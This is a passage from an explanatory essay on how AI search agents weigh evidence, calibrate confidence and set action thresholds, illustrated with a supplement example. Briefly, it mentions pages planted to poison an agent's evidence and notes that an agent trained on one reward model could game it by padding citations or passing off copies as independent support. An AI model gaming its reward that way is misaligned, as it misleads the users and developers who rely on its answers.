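Small misjudgements add up when there are many weak sources. Suppose an agent gives the extract a 0.2 probability of working, then finds a large, careful trial that showed no benefit. With a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the trial lowers the probability to 0.024. The agent also finds 20 shops that praise the extract, and gives each a ratio of 1.2. Together they multiply the odds by 38 and raise the probability to 0.49. If the shops would have praised the extract whether or not it worked, each ratio should have been 1, and the probability should have stayed at 0.024.

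The calculation would be correct if the 20 pages were independent and each deserved a ratio of 1.2. Swamping is therefore not an objection to the requirement of total evidence, but it shows how accurate the discounts need to be. If the pages had copied one another, counting them as a single report would limit the rise to 0.029.

Excluding evidence below a minimum quality standard protects an agent better than discounting it when someone plants pages on purpose, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, because an agent that ignores such pages is unaffected by their number. But a standard based on study design would admit a planted page that describes an imaginary randomised trial.

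### Stegenga's objection to fixed hierarchies

The cutoff for excluding evidence usually comes from an evidence hierarchy, such as the evidence pyramid described earlier. Stegenga argues that medicine should abandon these hierarchies. Even if an ideal randomised trial is better than an ideal observational study, people have to judge real studies, and some randomised trials are very poor.

His example is RECORD, a trial that GlaxoSmithKline began after smaller trials suggested that its diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused heart disease and death. The main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths with all cardiovascular hospital admissions. Many of these events probably had nothing to do with the drug, so including them made any difference between the groups look smaller. The participants were also unusually healthy and had heart attacks at about 40% of the rate of comparable people outside the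 trial. A rule that accepted only randomised trials would include RECORD but exclude the large observational studies that first suggested smoking causes lung cancer.

The best kind of study also depends on the question. Stegenga points out that most trials are better at detecting benefits than harms, and that most serious harms are discovered through observational reports after a drug is approved. An agent that reads only trials would find nothing about taking the extract with blood pressure tablets, and might mistake that lack of evidence for evidence of safety.

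A hierarchy also doesn't provide a way to combine evidence from different levels. According to Stegenga, people in practice ignore evidence from the lower levels. The philosopher Jeremy Howick has proposed weighing all sufficiently high-quality evidence together. Stegenga replies that Howick gives no reason for leaving out medium-quality evidence, whereas a principle of total evidence would include all the evidence.

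Some people answer such criticism by saying that rigid hierarchies are no longer used, a response discussed in *Are hierarchies history?* Under GRADE, for example, a strong observational study can be rated higher than a poor trial. Stegenga objects that GRADE still starts from one feature, randomisation, and then adjusts the rating in whole levels, which limits how much each flaw can count. That is a reasonable objection to GRADE's precision, but his examples of bad trials are mainly evidence against a fixed cutoff, since they don't show that randomisation is a poor starting point.

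Stegenga thinks that tools for scoring many features of a study are more informative than hierarchies, though he warns against overestimating the tools' rigour. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) rejects using such scores as weights, because many of the features may be unrelated to bias and a score doesn't show whether a flaw made the treatment look better or worse.

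### Pooling with an allowance for bias

Turner and colleagues estimate the bias itself, in the same units as the result. They first write down the question they want to answer and imagine a flawless version of each study. Internal bias is the difference between the real study and its flawless version, and might come from poor blinding. External bias is the difference between the flawless version and the question, and might come from a higher dose. The assessors estimate the likely size and direction of each bias and how uncertain they are. For biases that don't depend on the size of the treatment's effect, they then adjust the study's result:

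adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected bias

adjusted variance = standard error² + (standard deviation of the bias)²

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and the variance is its square. When studies are pooled, each gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance, so a less certain study counts for less.

Suppose an observational study estimates that a treatment improves a score by 10 points, with a standard error of 1. A randomised trial of the same treatment estimates 2 points, with a standard error of 3. If the agent accounts only for sampling error, the inverse-variance weights are 1 and 1/9, and the pooled estimate is 9.2. The agent might instead judge that the observational study could be biased in either direction, and give that bias a standard deviation of 4. The study's variance then rises from 1 to 17 (1 + 16), and its weight falls to 1/17. The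 trial now has more weight, and the pooled estimate is 4.8.

| Treatment of the observational study | Its share of the weight | Pooled estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled by precision alone | 90% | 9.2 | 7.3 to 11.1 |
| Allowed a bias with standard deviation 4 | 35% | 4.8 | 0.0 to 9.5 |
| Excluded | 0% | 2.0 | −3.9 to 7.9 |

The top and bottom rows use the same method with extreme assumptions about the observational study's bias. Pooling by precision alone assumes the study has no bias, while excluding it amounts to assuming the bias could be any size. If the agent also expected the study's estimate to be 3 points too high on average, it would first reduce that estimate from 10 to 7, and the pooled estimate would be 3.7.

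The same method shows when weak studies should outweigh a good one. Suppose ten observational studies like the first all report 10 points. If their biases are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the pooled estimate rises to 8.7. If all ten have the same bias, perhaps because healthier people choose the treatment, averaging them reduces only the chance error, and the pooled estimate is 4.9, barely higher than with one study.

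Turner and colleagues treat biases in different studies as independent, although they expect the biases to be positively correlated. They acknowledge that their method therefore discounts biased studies too little. An agent pooling studies that share a design or a sponsor should discount them more than this method does.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on injections of anti-D immunoglobulin during pregnancy. Some women lack a protein that their baby has on its red blood cells. If the baby's blood mixes with the mother's, she may produce antibodies that can harm a later baby. The injections help prevent this. A review for NICE, which advises the UK's health service, found 11 studies but based its main conclusions on the two most relevant. Turner and colleagues used eight, only one of them a randomised trial.

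Before adjustment, the odds of producing antibodies were 0.28 times as high with routine injections as without them (plausible range 0.17 to 0.46). After adjustment, the ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The benefit looked slightly larger, which can happen because some flaws hide a benefit, as when false positive test results in both groups make the groups look more alike. Although the variance almost tripled, as if the studies had recorded only about 40% as many cases, the evidence still strongly favoured the injections.

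### Where the bias figure comes from

In the anti-D example, the figures came from the judgement of four assessors, who were also the paper's authors. For each bias, they marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true value as not. Using one assessor's figures at a time gave odds ratios between 0.25 and 0.31, so the conclusion didn't depend on whose judgement the researchers used. However, the four had discussed the studies and agreed on a checklist of flaws beforehand, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent assessors would be. The work was also slow, with each study taking at least three hours for the checklist and about two more for the estimates.

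Researchers can also estimate bias from past research by comparing flawed trials with sound ones across many meta-analyses, which are studies that pool earlier results. The exaggerations that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite for poor random assignment and blinding are averages of this kind. But an average doesn't show how much the bias varies between studies, and that variation determines the weight. It also can't show how misleading a trial in younger adults would be for a 74-year-old. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, set out to combine evidence from past trials with experts' detailed assessments of each new trial.

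A wrong figure can change the answer substantially. In the example with estimates of 10 and 2, halving the standard deviation of the bias to 2 raises the pooled estimate from 4.8 to 7.1, and doubling it to 8 lowers the estimate to 3.0. An agent can sometimes avoid choosing an exact figure by working backwards from its decision. If the treatment is worth its cost only above 5 points, the pooled estimate is high enough only when the standard deviation is below about 3.7. The agent then only has to judge whether the likely bias is clearly smaller or larger than that, and if it can't tell, it knows that its decision depends on a guess.

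Turner and colleagues answer the charge that discounting is subjective by pointing out that exclusion requires an even stronger judgement. Reviewers who set a bar treat everything below it as worthless and everything above it as perfect. This argument is convincing for honest but flawed studies, but it doesn't apply to a page whose author could have written any number, because that number isn't an estimate of anything. An agent should exclude such a page, which is the same as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.

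### The optimiser's curse

Even unbiased evidence can mislead an agent that compares many options and chooses the one that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will, on average, turn out worse than estimated. An option can look best because it is good or because chance error raised its estimate, so the highest estimate is more likely to be too high.

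*Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

The problem is smaller when the options really differ, though less so than Smith and Winkler first reported. If each option is truly one standard error better than the next, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 according to their 2007 correction, up from 0.22 in the original paper. With gaps of three standard errors, the corrected figure is only 0.07.

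More options make the problem worse. Suppose an agent compares ten plant extracts that all lower blood pressure by 3 points, and each has one small trial with a standard error of 3. The best-looking extract will appear to lower blood pressure by 7.6 points on average. With 30 extracts, that figure rises to 9.1. If an extract is worth buying only when it lowers blood pressure by at least 5 points, the agent will usually buy one when it should buy none, even if every seller is honest.

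Mudd and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in online experiments, where companies use the same results to choose a change and to estimate its benefit. The estimate is more exaggerated when there is more chance error or the cut-off for selection is stricter. An agent can avoid this by estimating a product's effect from a trial it didn't use to choose that product.

When there is no other trial, the agent can shrink each estimate towards the average for similar products:

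shrunk estimate = average + share kept × (estimate − average)

share kept = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + standard error²)

Suppose similar extracts lower blood pressure by 3 points on average, and their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 2. A large trial of extract A finds a drop of 5 points with a standard error of 1. A small trial of extract B finds a drop of 8 with a standard error of 4. The shrunk estimate for A keeps 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, of the difference between its trial result and the average, which gives a drop of 4.6 points. The estimate for B keeps 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, which gives 4.0. A is therefore the better choice, even though B's trial found a larger drop.

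If the average and the variation are right, shrinking the estimates removes the expected disappointment, because each shrunk estimate is the effect to expect given the trial's result. A hierarchical analysis can estimate the average and the variation from the set of options. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later use this approach.

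Shrinking estimates towards the group average corrects for luck but not for a bias that all the options share. If every seller exaggerates by 2 points, the average is also 2 points too high, so the agent must subtract the expected bias before shrinking the estimates. Choosing the wrong comparison group also causes errors. An agent that shrinks its estimate for a well-tested drug towards the average for plant extracts may underestimate the drug.

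### Training agents to use sources well

A language model usually combines sources in words instead of calculating weights. If a systematic review found that the extract lowers blood pressure by 4 points and five shops promise 20, an agent might write that it lowers blood pressure "by 4 to 20 points", letting the poor sources dilute a good finding. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attempt to train agents to handle sources better using a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.

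The reward model works through up to six checks and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Does their support come from at least two independent origins?
4. If the retrieved pages conflict, does the answer acknowledge this?
5. If they agree, does the answer avoid overstating or understating what they support? If they conflict, does it explain which source supports which position?
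6. If they conflict, does the answer weigh their authority, date and consistency properly?

The score is the number of the failed check, or 7 if the answer passes every check that applies.

The researchers first examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed a test of correctness. The correctness test did not detect that a third of them cited several pages that traced back to too few independent origins, or that another 12.5% failed to mention a conflict between sources.

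Real answers rarely reached the later checks, so Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,160 cases. They started from real questions and search results, rewrote the answers to contain particular mistakes, and added pages where they needed a conflict or a second origin. A small model with 4 billion parameters gave the right score in 38% of cases before training and 84% afterwards. The best untrained model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 87% but is 80 times as large. Longer reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B scored 53% at medium reasoning effort and 42% at high effort.

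The team then used the trained 4-billion-parameter model to train a separate model that writes answers. The answer-writing model's average score on 512 questions, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Part of the gain came from citing pages, since the number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20. But among answers that passed, the share scoring 5 or more also rose, from 30% to 42%.

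The system penalises poor weighting less thoroughly than its written instructions suggest. Under the instructions for the sixth check, an answer should fail if it lets low-quality sources dilute a high-quality consensus. But the final system never applies that rule, because answers based on agreeing sources finish at the fifth check. That check penalises claims that go beyond the sources but doesn't assess the sources' quality. The rule against confident conclusions from low-authority sources applies only when sources conflict.

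An answer that accurately reports two independent blogs can therefore score 7, while one that relies on a single excellent systematic review scores 2. An agent trained only on this reward might learn to add a weaker source to a good one to pass the second check. Zhao and colleagues also recognise that an honest answer can't score above 3 when all its support has one origin, so a higher score may mean the agent has passed off copies as independent support.

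The data are mainly in Chinese and come from one service, and the trained model could rewrite its answer but not search again. The scores measure how well an answer uses the retrieved pages, not whether it is true, so Zhao and colleagues recommend using their checks alongside a test of correctness. To get an agent to discount weak evidence properly, a developer would also need to reward it for giving a good source more weight than a poor one when the two agree.

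## Calibration after searching

After weighing its sources, an agent has to settle on a probability to decide what to do next. A language model usually just states one, such as 80%, along with its answer, rather than calculating it with Bayes' theorem. The stated probability is useful only if the model is well calibrated, and searching the web can change both how often the model is right and the confidence it states.

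### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A perfectly calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it says 80%, and likewise for every other probability. *Accuracy* is the share of an agent's answers that are right. *Discrimination* is its ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 on average.

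To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. As Matsnev (2026) notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

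Suppose an agent is right on 7 of 10 answers. If it always states 90% confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, so its Brier score, the average squared error, is 0.25. If it always states 70%, the errors are 0.09 and 0.49, and the score is 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the amount by which 90% overstates the agent's accuracy. In general, an agent that assigns probability s to claims that are true with frequency q has an average score of q(1 − q) + (s − q)², which is lowest when s = q.

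All four agents in this table are right on 7 of 10 answers.

| What the agent says | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 99% when right, 95% when wrong | 0.28 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 100% on five answers, all right; 40% on five, two of them right | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The agent that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to act on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also points out this problem. The agent that says 99% or 95% is badly overconfident, but a developer who knew its record could use those two numbers to separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly.

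In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) improved a trained search agent's calibration but achieved little discrimination. They used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. Across eight sets of questions, the average ECE fell from 0.518 to 0.151, the lowest of any method they tried. But the average AUROC was only 0.538, and the Brier score was 0.249, almost exactly what an agent would get by saying 50% every time.

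Lin and colleagues also show that an agent can be calibrated on each step of a task without being calibrated on the whole task. Suppose the woman's assistant is right to give an 80% probability that the extract will lower her blood pressure and an 80% probability that it is safe with her tablet. The chance that both are true is 64% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how often the two mistakes coincide.

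### Surer of its mistakes

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how tools affect the confidence of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered from memory, then with a prompt that let it use a tool, and finally after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reached with the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for mathematics.

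The researchers compared the model's confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. The table shows one set of questions for each tool.

| Set-up | Search: accuracy | Search: confidence when wrong | Code: accuracy | Code: confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 15.5% | 0.88 | 63.4% | 0.97 |
| Tool, prompt only | 34.3% | 0.90 | 48.6% | 0.91 |
| Tool, with training | 43.1% | 0.95 | 77.0% | 0.89 |

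With search, the model answered far more questions correctly but became more confident in its wrong answers. The same happened on a second set of factual questions, where confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.86 to 0.97. With code, confidence in wrong answers fell on all three sets of mathematics problems, even when the untrained model used the tool badly and became less accurate, but it remained very high, at 0.87 or more.

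About two-thirds of the rise in confidence in wrong answers on the first set of factual questions came with the training, so search alone doesn't explain all of it. Training lowered confidence in wrong answers with code.

More confident mistakes don't necessarily mean a larger calibration error overall, although Xuan and colleagues describe the search result as a marked deterioration in calibration. After training, the search agent had an ECE of 0.528 on the first set, so its average confidence was at most 53 points above its accuracy. If the model without search was about as confident overall as it was on the wrong answers, its gap was over 70 points. Search may therefore have narrowed the overall gap by raising accuracy more than confidence. The confident mistakes still matter for an agent that acts whenever its confidence passes a fixed level, since a mistake stated at 95% can pass a cut-off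 that would stop one stated at 88%.

The proposed cause is a difference in feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns results, even when none answer the question. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the existence of results as a sign that it is right, the search itself as due diligence, and passages that merely share words with the question as support.

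This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The tool and the type of question changed together, so something about mathematics could also explain the difference. A stronger test would give the same model both tools on the same questions and vary how often each tool reported a failure.

If the explanation is right, the woman's assistant risks becoming miscalibrated when it searches for whether the extract is safe to take with her tablet. It might find ten pages about the extract and none about the combination. The search would have returned those pages whether or not the combination was safe, so they should not change the assistant's estimate of how likely it is to be safe.

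### Rewarding honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with a reward that depends on stated confidence c, from 0 to 1:

reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂c²

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the agent's stated confidence affects its score. If both are 1, a right answer at 90% confidence scores 1.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. With equal weights, the agent gets the highest average score by stating its true probability of being right.

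The reward keeps a wide gap between right and wrong answers because accuracy fell under an earlier reward. That reward started at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and subtracted the squared error, so right and wrong answers given with zero confidence earned the same. Under that reward, the 3-billion-parameter model became better at recognising its failures, and its ECE on the first set of factual questions fell to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

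The new reward avoided that collapse. It improved calibration most on a set of questions that the agents had not trained on, where the small model's ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192 and its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 36.6%. On the first set of factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303, which is still a large error.

*DualStake* tested the same reward on a 7-billion-parameter model and found a smaller benefit. Average ECE fell from 0.518 to 0.300, but accuracy also fell, from 37.0% to 33.5%, and calibration became worse on two of the eight sets. *DualStake* promotes a rival reward, which reduced ECE to 0.178 without losing accuracy. In simplified form, an agent gains its stated confidence when it is right and loses the same amount when it is wrong, with that amount limited to between 10% and 90%. The agent's best strategy is to say 90% whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong,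 so it has little reason to distinguish a 60% chance from an 85% chance.

The comparison between tools used a single small model, and the largest model that Xuan and colleagues trained had 7 billion parameters. All their questions had short, known answers. When an agent judges whether an extract is safe for one person, there is no known answer to check against, so a developer would find it much harder to reward calibrated confidence.

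### Stronger models

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) had GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 783 factual questions about events before their training data ended, first without web search and then with up to two searches per question. The current results come from runs in August 2026. Accuracy rose for all four models, from 52.3% to 84.6% for GPT-5 mini and from 75.5% to 90.7% for GPT-5. But expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score got worse for every model, which Kale attributes to overconfidence.

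That explanation doesn't fit the sizes of these changes well. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.093 to its ECE, yet Kale reports an ECE of 0.17. Either GPT-5 was also underconfident about many right answers, or the figures contain an error. The study is therefore weak evidence that search makes strong models overconfident.

In its other results, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 78% of questions when it searched once but only 35% when it searched twice. The extra search probably didn't cause most of those mistakes, since a model is more likely to search again when a question is hard. An agent that has to keep searching should therefore be less confident in its answer, even if it eventually finds a page that seems to settle the matter.

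In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found severe overconfidence in coding agents working without web search. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a separate copy of each model estimated the chance that that model's solution would work.

| Model | Tasks completed successfully | Average prediction after seeing the solution |
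|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |

The copies that made the predictions could read files but not run tests, so these results don't contradict Xuan and colleagues' finding about code interpreters. The suggested advantage of code interpreters is that they report errors.

Seeing a finished solution may make it harder to judge whether the solution is correct. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before anyone attempted the task than after seeing a solution, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. *DualStake* reports a similar pattern in search agents, whose confidence was better calibrated just after the last search than after they wrote an answer. An agent might therefore do better to record a probability before it drafts its recommendation.

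Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered confidence about equally on successes and failures, so it improved calibration but not discrimination. Rescaling the original estimates worked much better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. The bug search lowered the other two models' confidence more on failures than on successes, as a useful check should, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance. The woman's assistant could similarly search for reports of harm from combining the extract with blood pressure tablets before estimating whether the combination is safe.

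In 87% of cases, all three models agreed beforehand on whether they would succeed at the task, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An agent that asks two more models to confirm its estimate may therefore get answers that are just as overconfident.

### Evidence from forecasting

Forecasting is a harder test because nobody knows the answers when the agents make their predictions. In *TimeSeek* (2026), Lee, Mostafa and Shastri gave ten models 150 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as elections and economic figures. Each model forecast every question at five points in time, with and without web search. The researchers blocked search results from after the forecast date and hid the market's prices.

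They compared each model's Brier score with the score of the market's own probabilities:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

Search improved the overall score of all ten models by between 0.14 and 0.59, where a positive score means the model beat the market. This is evidence against a general rule that searching makes an agent's probabilities worse. It doesn't show that search improved calibration in particular, since better discrimination also lowers the Brier score.

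However, search worsened the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, and for 7 of the 10 models on political questions. Without search, GPT-5.2's Brier score on politics was about the same as the market's, but with search it was 48% higher. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each topic had only 30 questions, so some of these differences may be chance.

The models also did worst relative to the market when market odds were closest to certainty. When Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the market by more than 20 percentage points, it won 81% of the time if market odds were close to even, but only 20% of the time if they were close to certainty. An agent whose estimate is far from a well-informed consensus should doubt its own estimate first.

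The best forecasting agents now perform about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the contest, warned when it reported a similarly close result in the spring that failing to find a clear difference doesn't prove a tie. A second contest, ForecastBench, appears to show a similar result, judging by the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

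These bots search for news, so agents can produce good probabilities after searching. But their developers built them for forecasting, and many had earlier rounds to learn from. Some also used methods that a general assistant may not use. According to its developer, the bot that won in the spring ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined the results of multiple runs. Metaculus's own bots had to describe how the answer could turn out to be yes and how it could be no before giving a probability.

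Combining forecasts helped only when the forecasters were good. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the ten best nearly matched them.

### Does recalibration change what an agent does?

When an agent is predictably overconfident, a developer can recalibrate it using how often it was right at each level of stated confidence. Isotonic regression fits a rule that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy without reversing the order of any two answers. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used it to convert a model's confidence before any search, cutting expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of questions from 0.618 to 0.029.

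*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested whether such a correction changes an agent's decisions. Three models answered questions first without evidence, then again after each of three batches of passages. Chhikara stored every answer and its stated confidence, then replayed them under a fixed rule. The agent gave its answer if its confidence was at least 0.7, and otherwise retrieved the next batch. If its confidence was still below 0.7 after the third batch, the agent declined to answer or referred the question elsewhere.

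The two replays used identical answers and passages, but one used the original confidence scores and the other used recalibrated ones, so only the scores could change what the agent did. Each cell shows the result before and after recalibration.

| Model and question set | Questions answered | Answers given that were right | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 100.0% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 83.1% | 42.1% → 46.3% |
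| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 70.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 60.9% → 75.9% |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | 15.9% → 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 91.4% → 36.0% | 49.9% → 80.3% | 45.6% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 95.4% → 65.3% | 43.7% → 59.5% | 41.7% → 38.8% |

Recalibration made the agents retrieve more and answer less, and their answers were right more often. On MuSiQue, the harder set, they also withheld many right answers. Mistral Small 4 gave wrong answers to 84% of the MuSiQue questions before recalibration and 4% afterwards. Whether losing right answers to avoid wrong ones is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. It would be a poor trade in a quiz but a very good one for an agent deciding whether to switch off a medication reminder.

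A recalibrated confidence of 70% still didn't guarantee 70% accuracy. On MuSiQue, only 45.5% of the answers that Mistral gave were right. Chhikara fitted one conversion rule to both question sets, using answers the models gave before seeing any evidence, so the rule could be wrong for harder questions or for answers given after a search.

The rule reduced calibration error before retrieval and after the first two batches, but increased it after the third for all three models. By then, Mistral's answers had become much more accurate, which cut the ECE of its original confidence from 44 points without evidence to 15. The rule still lowered that confidence as if no evidence had been retrieved, which raised the ECE to 23 points.

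The original confidence of all three models was better calibrated after three batches than before any retrieval, the opposite of what Kale found with web search. But Chhikara's batches included passages known to support the correct answer, and a real search may find none. Search can bring an agent's accuracy closer to its confidence when it finds good evidence, but poor results may raise confidence without improving the answer.

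A developer should check calibration separately at each stage of an agent's work. Lin and colleagues followed agents for up to 50 steps and found that combining results from all stages could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the step number.

Even a perfectly calibrated agent wouldn't necessarily know when to search again. In Chhikara's test, another batch of passages corrected a wrong answer 17.7% of the time and spoiled a right one 3.6% of the time, but the agent's confidence applied only to its current answer, not to how much the next batch would help. The woman's assistant might correctly put the chance that the extract is safe with her tablet at 50%. If a published trial of the combination exists, one more search could change that figure substantially.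 If nobody has studied the combination, further searching won't help, and the assistant would do better to ask her pharmacist.

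## How much evidence an action needs

A well-calibrated probability can be high enough for one action and too low for another, as with ordering the extract and switching off the reminder. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient for it.

### The action threshold

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor either treats or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If p is the probability of disease, treating has the better expected result when

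p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. The same algebra works for any claim an action depends on, where B is the gain if the claim is true and H is the loss if it is false.

The woman's diagnosis is certain, so the doubt is about the extract. Suppose her assistant gives a probability of 0.35 both to the claim that taking the extract with her tablet would help and to the claim that the extract could replace the tablet. The replacement claim deserves a much lower probability, but keeping the two equal isolates the effect of the stakes. The units of gain and loss are arbitrary.

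| Action | B | H | Threshold | Expected result at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the extract | 10 | 2 | 0.17 | 3.5 − 1.3 = 2.2 |
| Switch off the tablet reminder | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 3.5 − 58.5 = −55 |

The assistant should order the extract and leave the reminder on. Even the 0.8 probability from the imagined trial in women her age would be below 0.9.

An agent should act when the odds that the claim is true exceed H/B, so only the ratio of H to B matters. The reminder needs odds of 9 to 1, and a probability of 0.35 gives odds of about 0.54 to 1, so the assistant would need new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 17. The small trial's likelihood ratio was 4, and that was for a much easier claim.

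B and H both compare acting with not acting, so a downside that comes with acting regardless of the outcome belongs in both. If the capsules cause a stomach upset counted as 1 unit whether or not they work, B for the order falls to 9, H rises to 3, and the threshold rises to 0.25.

Pauker and Kassirer's original formula also covers only uncertainty about the diagnosis. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) adds the risk that the treatment fails. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and a drug works in 70% of people who have it. The drug then has a 56% chance of helping the patient. If a failed treatment does as much harm as an unnecessary one, 56% is the probability to compare with the threshold.

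Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice. Someone who has had a blood clot may have another, and doctors diagnose the new clot only once it has formed. The chance of a clot is then both the probability of "disease" and the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. For such cases they treat the underlying condition as certain and calculate a threshold for the risk of the event:

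threshold risk = (relative badness of the treatment's harm × chance of that harm) / share of events that treatment prevents

Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80% of new clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the untreated risk of a clot is above 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad, the threshold is 5%. In the supplement case, the assistant shouldn't multiply the H of 90 by the chance of a stroke, because H already allows for most people who stop their tablets not having one.

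### When to search first

An agent can often look for more evidence before it acts. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where the doctor can also order a test, so there are two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, treat at once if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and test first if it is between them.

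The value of information is the expected gain from learning more before deciding. Suppose acting gains 10 if a claim is true (B) and loses 10 if it is false (H), and the probability that it is true is 0.35. Acting now has an expected result of 3.5 − 6.5 = −3, so not acting is better, with a result of 0. An agent that knew the truth would act only if the claim was true, gaining 10 with a probability of 0.35. Perfect information is therefore worth 3.5, and no search on this question can be worth more.

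When the probability p is below the action threshold, perfect information is worth p × B, the expected gain the agent would otherwise miss. Above the threshold, it is worth (1 − p) × H, the expected loss the agent would avoid. Its value is greatest at the threshold.

Real searches are less informative. The last column of the next table assumes a search that finds a favourable result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false.

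| Decision, at a probability of 0.35 | Best action without searching | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the extract (B 10, H 2) | Order | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| Even stakes (B 10, H 10) | Don't act | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Switch off the reminder (B 10, H 90) | Leave it on | 3.5 | 0 |

The imperfect search is worth nothing for the reminder, although the stakes are highest there. A favourable result would raise the probability from 0.35 to 0.68, which is still below 0.9, so the assistant would leave the reminder on regardless of what the search found. An agent should skip a search if it can't think of a result that would change its action.

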